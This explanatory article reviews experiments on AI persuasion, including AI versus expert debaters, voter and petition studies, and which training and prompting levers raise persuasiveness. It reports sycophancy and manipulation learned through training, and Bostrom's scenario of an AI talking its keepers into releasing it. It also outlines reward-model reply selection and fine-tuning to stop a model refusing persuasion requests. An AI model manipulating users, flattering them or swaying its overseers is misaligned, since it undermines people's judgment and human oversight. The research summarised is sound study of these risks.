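# AI persuasion and the line between guidance and manipulation

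## What is AI persuasion, and why does it worry people?

AI persuasion is the influence that artificial intelligence systems have, through communication, on what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently. In experiments, chatbots now shift people's stated opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect carries over to ordinary life and which kinds of influence are acceptable.

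In one experiment on AI persuasion, a participant told GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the company OpenAI, that burning jet fuel was not hot enough to melt the steel girders of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. The chatbot agreed that jet fuel burns at up to about 1,000 degrees Celsius, while steel melts at around 1,500. But it replied that steel fails well before it melts and loses about half its strength at 650 degrees, so the fires could have weakened the frames until the floors above came down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, reprints the exchange, which comes from an experiment described in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed some conspiracy theory and had most of them argue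 about it with the chatbot for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. One participant told the chatbot that its answer "really shifted my imagination" about the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly controls world events.

These people changed a belief, meaning an idea of what is true. An attitude is a judgment for or against something, such as distrust of the government or support for a policy, and it can persist after someone gives up a belief that supported it. Actions are distinct from both. In their second study, Costello and colleagues asked participants what they intended to do. Those who had argued with the chatbot were more inclined to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory was already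 low and did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Intentions are self-reported, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also observed what people did. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. In their other studies, the researchers measured attitudes towards British policies. They cite earlier work in which a conversation's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, so success at changing one is weak evidence of success at changing the other.

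### Persuasion, manipulation and guidance

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Rational persuasion uses honest reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation influences a person by evading or impairing their judgment, though philosophers and AI researchers dispute the exact definition. Guidance is influence that helps a person decide by their own aims and judgment, as advice or teaching can.

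Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to change jobs. If the chatbot asks what they want from work and explains how well each job would provide it, that is guidance. If it uses accurate pay figures to argue that they should leave, that is rational persuasion. If it invents a deadline to panic them into deciding, that is manipulation.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The case for the broader usage is partly practical. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that a persuader instructed only to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative tactics, and that there may be no clear line between them. It gives the selective use of facts as an example.

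In the conspiracy experiment, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading, which makes the conversations look like rational persuasion. But the researchers had told the chatbot to "very effectively persuade" participants out of their theory, and had not told it to present any evidence for the other side. Few people will object to this one-sidedness when the conclusion is as well supported as the fact that heat weakens steel, but it would be harder to defend for a doubtful conclusion, even if every claim were accurate.

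### Where the influence comes from

In the most familiar case, a user or an organisation instructs an AI system to persuade, as researchers do in nearly all the experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message during the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. Criminals use AI-generated messages to coax people into sending money or revealing sensitive information. The target may not know what is happening, but somebody chose the goal and can in principle be held responsible for it.

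A developer can also bias a system that many people use for other purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the companies behind the most capable models could decide which positions those models will and will not argue for. This would give the companies influence even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI. Users may not notice the bias. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 1,506 people spent about five minutes writing about social media with suggestions from a biased AI. Their opinions moved by about 13 points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Unlike the participants in the conspiracy study, they had not sat down to hear an argument. Advertising raises the same problem, since many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations.

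A model can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. After its first training on text, a model goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's replies and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. But people may prefer a reply because it flatters them or sounds confident, so the model can learn to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. They also cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

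Wherever its aims come from, a sufficiently persuasive system might also sway the people who supervise it.

### How the worry developed

That possibility was prominent in the early literature. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a machine far more intelligent than people in nearly every area, and counted social manipulation among the abilities that could help it gain power. Such a machine might win human supporters, or talk its keepers into releasing it from an isolated computer.

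In a 2021 essay on risks from AI persuasion, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes thought that persuasive systems might arrive before systems that could plan strategically over months, partly because persuasion is easy to train. Raters can report at once whether an argument convinced them, but it may take an expert to check whether the argument is correct. The system also wouldn't need extraordinary skill. Friends and partners probably influence people's views so much because they spend so much time with them, and an AI companion or assistant could do the same. Barnes doubted, however, that an untrusted stranger can easily change a person's important actions in a short conversation, and guessed that the threat from AI persuasion is perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own.

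Others worried about how such tools would affect discussion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Wei Dai, who imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any target audience and returns the arguments that audience would find most convincing. With such a system in use, people could hardly join a discussion without putting their values at risk.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this idea in October 2023. He expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The forecast is hard to score because "superhuman persuasion" can mean either persuading better than the best humans on average or being able to move most people to almost any belief. Experiments can test the first and have begun to confirm it for text conversations,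 but none has come close to showing the second. Elon Musk seemed to have something like the second, stronger meaning in mind in an October 2026 post reproduced by Tadepalli. He predicted that many people, perhaps including himself, would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", where "one-shotted" is slang for being overwhelmed at the first encounter.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was less than a year old when Altman made the forecast. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Many people only want help with a letter or a piece of code, so not every weekly user is a target of persuasion. The number matters most for influence that users don't request, because a slant in a popular model, deliberate or accidental, already has the audience that a campaign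 would have to find.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most evidence on the strength of AI persuasion comes from experiments with much the same design. In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first gave a policy stance three ratings from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned participants to chat with an AI persuader or to join a comparison group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes. After chatting, everyone in both groups rated the stance again.

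Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else that might affect the result. Researchers need a comparison group because people's ratings drift when they answer the same question twice. Costello and colleagues had their comparison group talk with the chatbot about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell in that group too, by about 1% in the first study and 3% in the second. Without the comparison, the researchers would have attributed that drop to persuasion.

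Preregistration is another safeguard. Before collecting data, researchers file a plan that fixes what they will measure and how they will analyse it. This makes it harder to try many analyses and publish the most striking result.

In a hypothetical experiment, two hundred people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and a computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for the charge.

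| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the charge | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Chatbot discusses a neutral topic | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. Real groups rarely start out exactly level, so researchers usually estimate the effect with an equation. In its simplest form:

rating after = a + b × rating before + c × group + error

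Here "group" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the comparison group. The number c is the effect, the expected difference in percentage points between the final ratings of two people who gave the same initial rating, only one of whom heard the argument.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Simon compares an average shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. Some researchers therefore also count how many people crossed the middle of the scale. In the first conspiracy study, 27% of those who argued with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

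Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. In the invented example, the first group's average rose by 12 points, which is 30% of its starting value of 40. Costello and colleagues' headline figure of about 20% is likewise a share of the participants' initial belief. The effect relative to the comparison group was 16.8 percentage points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate was 13.8 to 19.7. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated in this way would contain the true effect.

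A rating taken minutes after a conversation may reflect only a passing impression or a wish to please the researchers. Follow-up surveys help, but some people never answer them, and those people may be the ones who returned to their old beliefs. Costello and colleagues contacted their first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old beliefs. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but when the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points remained.

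## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

AI systems now appear to be more persuasive than people in written conversations between strangers. AI models from 2025 and 2026 changed people's views on policy by about 5 percentage points more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. In experiments reported before mid-2025, AI systems and people were about equally persuasive on average.

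### Rough parity until 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared language models with human persuaders. It expressed the gap between the AI's average result and the humans' in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results spread around the average. On this scale, 0 is a tie, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small difference. The combined difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An older meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, reached much the same conclusion, except that AI was worse than people at changing what someone intended to do.

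The seven studies disagreed far more than chance would explain, probably because they tested different things. Of their twelve comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that preceded GPT-4, and seven tested a single written message that readers could not reply to. Some researchers measured support for a policy, while others only asked how effective a message seemed. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, these accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. Tadepalli thinks this explains why newer studies, which put frontier models (the most capable of their time) into live conversation, find AI more persuasive than people. That is plausible, but the analysis is weak support for it, because Hölbling and colleagues estimated six quantities from only twelve results. Their analysis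 also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would be more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal, which is hard to believe.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had already found AI more persuasive than people. The researchers gave participants a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct ones. During the quiz, participants chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose it.

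Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one, although Claude convinced quiz takers of the wrong answer less than half the time. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not.

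### The contest with experts

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary members of an online research panel, so Liu and colleagues left open whether AI could beat skilled persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They used AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten positions on British policy, and the researchers instructed the AI to argue from information. They did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

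The weakest human group was a representative sample of 132 British panel members. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The last group was 19 canvassers hired from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

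The debaters voted to choose the policy positions they expected to argue best. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, which depended on how their results compared with the AI's. The effects below are in percentage points, relative to people who chatted about a neutral topic.

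| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | As above, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

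The AI's effect was about 13 points, and the uncoached debaters' effect was roughly two thirds of that. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which guards against mistaking luck for skill but could also understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates exceeded the AI's by a statistically significant margin, fewer than chance alone would be likely to produce.

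The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Competitive debaters train to impress judges, which is not quite the same as changing the mind of the person they are talking to. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reserves the label "peak human level" for people such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and the experiments included nobody like them. Persuaders and listeners were also strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. The chat software may also have held the human persuaders back slightly, because it blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text and did not let them type while they waited for a reply.

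### What gave the AI its lead

Perhaps the debaters only needed to learn the AI's methods. The researchers gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. With it they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The table's 4.6 for the uncoached debaters is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

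For some listeners, the researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' usual message length and delay. In the first experiment, the debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. That adds up to roughly 1,900 words per conversation from the AI and fewer than 300 from a coached debater. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

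When held to human length and speed, the AI argued no better than the champions. This offers little reassurance about text conversations, where chatbots don't have to wait 92 seconds before answering. But it suggests that the AI's lead might be smaller in speech, where it cannot deliver 300 words at once. The researchers tested only text, though, and spoken persuasion differs in other ways, such as the chance to build rapport.

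Volume may help because it raises claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining gap between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

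This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers never varied the number of claims by itself. Slowing the AI changed the length and pace of its responses as well as the claims in them. The researchers also can't tell why more claims would persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

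The claims did not have to be true. The researchers used an automated system to pick out each claim and check it by searching the web. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so, but listeners hardly noticed. They were barely more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

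### Real money, and ten months later

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and hired 18 of its canvassers at £140 an hour. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations concretely achieve. Conversations typically lasted about ten minutes.

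Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The result shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act, and not only at changing their opinions. However, the study involved a single charity and a small sum that participants had only just earned, and the canvassers, who usually work face to face, had to type.

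In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

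The faint remaining shift suggests that some people had changed their minds, since those who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep it up for months. But because the effect faded, a single conversation, even with the best persuader in the study, changes little in the long run. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant return to conspiracy beliefs after two months. The shorter interval may explain the difference, or a fact about steel may stay with people longer than an opinion on policy. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

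### Voters in three countries

A conversation with an AI can shift people's preferences between well-known candidates, which should be harder to change than the loose opinions many people hold on policy. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI for about six minutes before the 2024 presidential election. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, and the researchers then randomly assigned them an AI that argued for one of the two. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI moved a little over 2 points towards Trump. About a third of the overall effect remained after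 41 days.

The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants. In these, the AI moved participants who opposed its candidate by around 10 points. Another 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics with the AI, and their opinions shifted by 10 to 14 points on average. One of the journal's referees noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known politicians, and that people often assume opinions of Trump in particular won't change. An AI can probably persuade people more on questions they have thought less about. In line with this, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

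News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention. That would be enough to decide a close election if people voted as they said they would, but the researchers did not observe anyone's vote. Nature Asia's press release on the work, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who agree to that may be more open to argument than the average voter.

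One referee also objected that the researchers had fitted more than forty models without correcting for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs many tests will find some "significant" results by chance, so this casts doubt on the findings about particular topics and groups, though less on the main shift. The researchers also found that in all three countries, AIs arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, even though every AI had been told to stick to facts.

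Lin and colleagues compared their AI's results with earlier research instead of testing it against human persuaders. In that research, professional video advertisements typically moved opinions on policy issues by about 4.5 points. The psychedelics result is two or three times as large, but the earlier studies had different participants and settings, so the comparison is only rough.

### Against campaign advertisements

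*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares advertisements with AI in the same experiment. Its two studies, with 19,145 participants, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state tuition, the reduced fee that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing for this policy, others chatted with an AI that argued for it, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video.

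The advertisement raised the share of people who said they supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3 on average. These figures are not comparable with those from Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured shifts in average ratings instead.

Chen and colleagues planned the same comparison for an increase in the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the human video blank, so only the immigration result is a direct test. For the minimum wage, they took an advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it to match their new participants. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the AI.

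Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. In the second study, which had no human competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants to its side on average, relative to the comparison group. The figure was 15.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7% for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. All four had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. This may reflect the participants more than the models, because each AI argued against the view its listener already held and so faced different people on each side.

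These experiments also provide some of the better evidence that AI persuasion has improved. In a similar 2025 study, Chen, Kalla, Le and three colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and an earlier Claude model. Nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues came from that study. The change to a clear AI lead is more informative than a difference between unrelated studies because the same team used a similar design both times, although the topics and human messages may still have differed.

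But a conversation exposes people to much more persuasion than an advertisement does. In the first study, the typical chat ran to seven turns and contained 614 words from the AI, several times what an advocate can say in a minute. The experiment shows that a chat with an AI can be more persuasive than a short video, which is a fair comparison for a campaign deciding how to use a voter's attention. It doesn't show that the AI's arguments were better, and it doesn't account for how hard it would be to get voters to chat, when an advertisement can just appear in front of them.

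### Signing petitions

Apart from the donation experiment, all of this evidence concerns what people say they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the suffering of mother pigs. Participants first talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. They could then sign with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

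In the first of two experiments, the conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points relative to a neutral chat, and in the second by 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These actions took little effort or money, and the researchers caution that it may be difficult to hold people's attention for long enough outside a paid survey.

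The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not reliably collect the most signatures. The researchers compared fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlations between increased support and signatures were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero, which suggests that changing minds and prompting action are different skills.

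With so few versions to compare, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. A very close relationship looks unlikely, though, and the results for individual strategies support this. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could mix all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when and how to act.

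This limits what anyone can conclude from the contest with the debaters. The AI changed attitudes more than they did, apparently by supplying more information, but information gave it no special advantage in collecting signatures. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether AI would have collected more signatures than people. The researchers reviewed other experiments on petition signing and found that the AI's effects were at least as large as many from face-to-face canvassing, but those experiments varied a great deal.

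The AI shifted attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had already agreed with it and needed a reason to act.

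## What makes an AI system persuasive, and does the truth have an advantage?

An AI system's persuasiveness depends more on its post-training and instructions than on its size or what it knows about the listener. The most effective training and instructions seem to work mainly by getting the system to make more factual claims, which may or may not be true. In experiments on conspiracy theories, most chatbots could raise people's belief about as much as they could lower it, although telling them to be accurate made them much less effective at raising it.

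*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that compared these influences. British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once. The average conversation moved people's views by 9.4 percentage points relative to a comparison group.

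| Lever | What the researchers compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in the first training | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training to persuade, open models | Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness with not doing so | 2.3 |
| Training to persuade, frontier models | The same | 0.6 |
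| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the listener with none | 0.4 |

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, close to the third that remained after 41 days in the American election experiment.

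### Size and post-training

The estimate for model size comes from a trend across 17 models, the largest of which used more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. The trend was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the researchers could give them all the same post-training. Among models post-trained by their own developers, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger.

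The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached only 8.6 points. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, yet the gap between them was larger than the 3.2 points the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They couldn't tell which change was responsible, because OpenAI keeps its post-training details private.

### How to train a model to persuade

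The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion. From their first experiment, they had thousands of conversations and each listener's ratings before and after, so they knew which conversations had worked. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

The other method relies on a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be.

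1. The reward model, a version of GPT-4o, learns from 56,283 conversations to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far it will move the listener.
2. In a new conversation, the persuader drafts at least 12 replies to the listener's latest message.
3. The reward model scores every draft.
4. The software sends the draft with the highest score, the listener answers, and the process starts again from the second step.

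If h is the conversation so far and R is the reward model's prediction, then:

reply sent = whichever of r₁, r₂, …, r₁₂ has the highest R(h, r)

Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 on open models, while imitation added a statistically insignificant 0.3. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need to use the largest models or accept their developers' safeguards. Frontier models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference. The gains could be larger if the drafts for each reply used different persuasion strategies, since here they all used the same one.

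Choosing among drafts leaves the persuader itself unchanged. A developer can instead train the model itself to favour the better replies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did this with pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which (the "winner") had moved readers more than the other. For each pair, training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

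gap = log [P_new(winner) / P_old(winner)] − log [P_new(loser) / P_old(loser)]

loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

P_old is the probability that the model would have written the argument before this stage of training, and P_new is the probability now. The gap starts at zero and widens as the model comes to favour the winner. The loss is smallest when the gap reaches 1/(2τ), so the researchers choose τ to set how far the model should move from its earlier behaviour.

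Their experiment produced nearly the opposite results from Hackenburg and colleagues'. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it on pairs then added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Dalmiere and colleagues first trained their model on web pages about conspiracy theories to stop it refusing requests to persuade, and the imitation stage only had to improve on that model. In the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 moved readers no more than a neutral text did, which suggests that one-off texts on these issues had little effect. Picking the best of a dozen replies at every turn of a live conversation is also a different task from learning to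 write a better essay. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are the better guide to what training can do for a chatbot, but not every method that rewards persuasive text will necessarily work.

### More claims, less accuracy

To compare instructions, the researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches from political campaigning did worse than that simple instruction: deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values. Both may still work for human persuaders, who might seem more sincere to listeners.

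The strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions tested, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Similarly, in the contest against the debaters, slowing the AI reduced the number of claims it made and removed its lead.

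A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make models significantly more persuasive.

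The researchers then estimated the effect of using the best setting of every lever at once. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations the AI made 22.5 claims, about four times the average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. Once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, suggests that a model pushed to produce more facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. The researchers also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims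 by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information. One method included the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it in the AI's instructions. The others added details such as age, party and education to the training data or gave them to the reward model. Overall, personalisation raised the effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method raised it by more than one point. Many people had expected personalisation to be AI's greatest strength, especially after the controversy over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to target voters with messages based on their personal data.

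Other researchers have reported much larger effects. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants in all, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. They also cite a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which access to personal information raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by 81.2%.

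The 81.2% increase is in the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a human persuader had an even chance of success, GPT-4 would have a 64.4% chance. More importantly, the study compared GPT-4 with personal information to humans without it. The result therefore combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had over people without it, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.43 points, which come from comparing an AI with and without the information.

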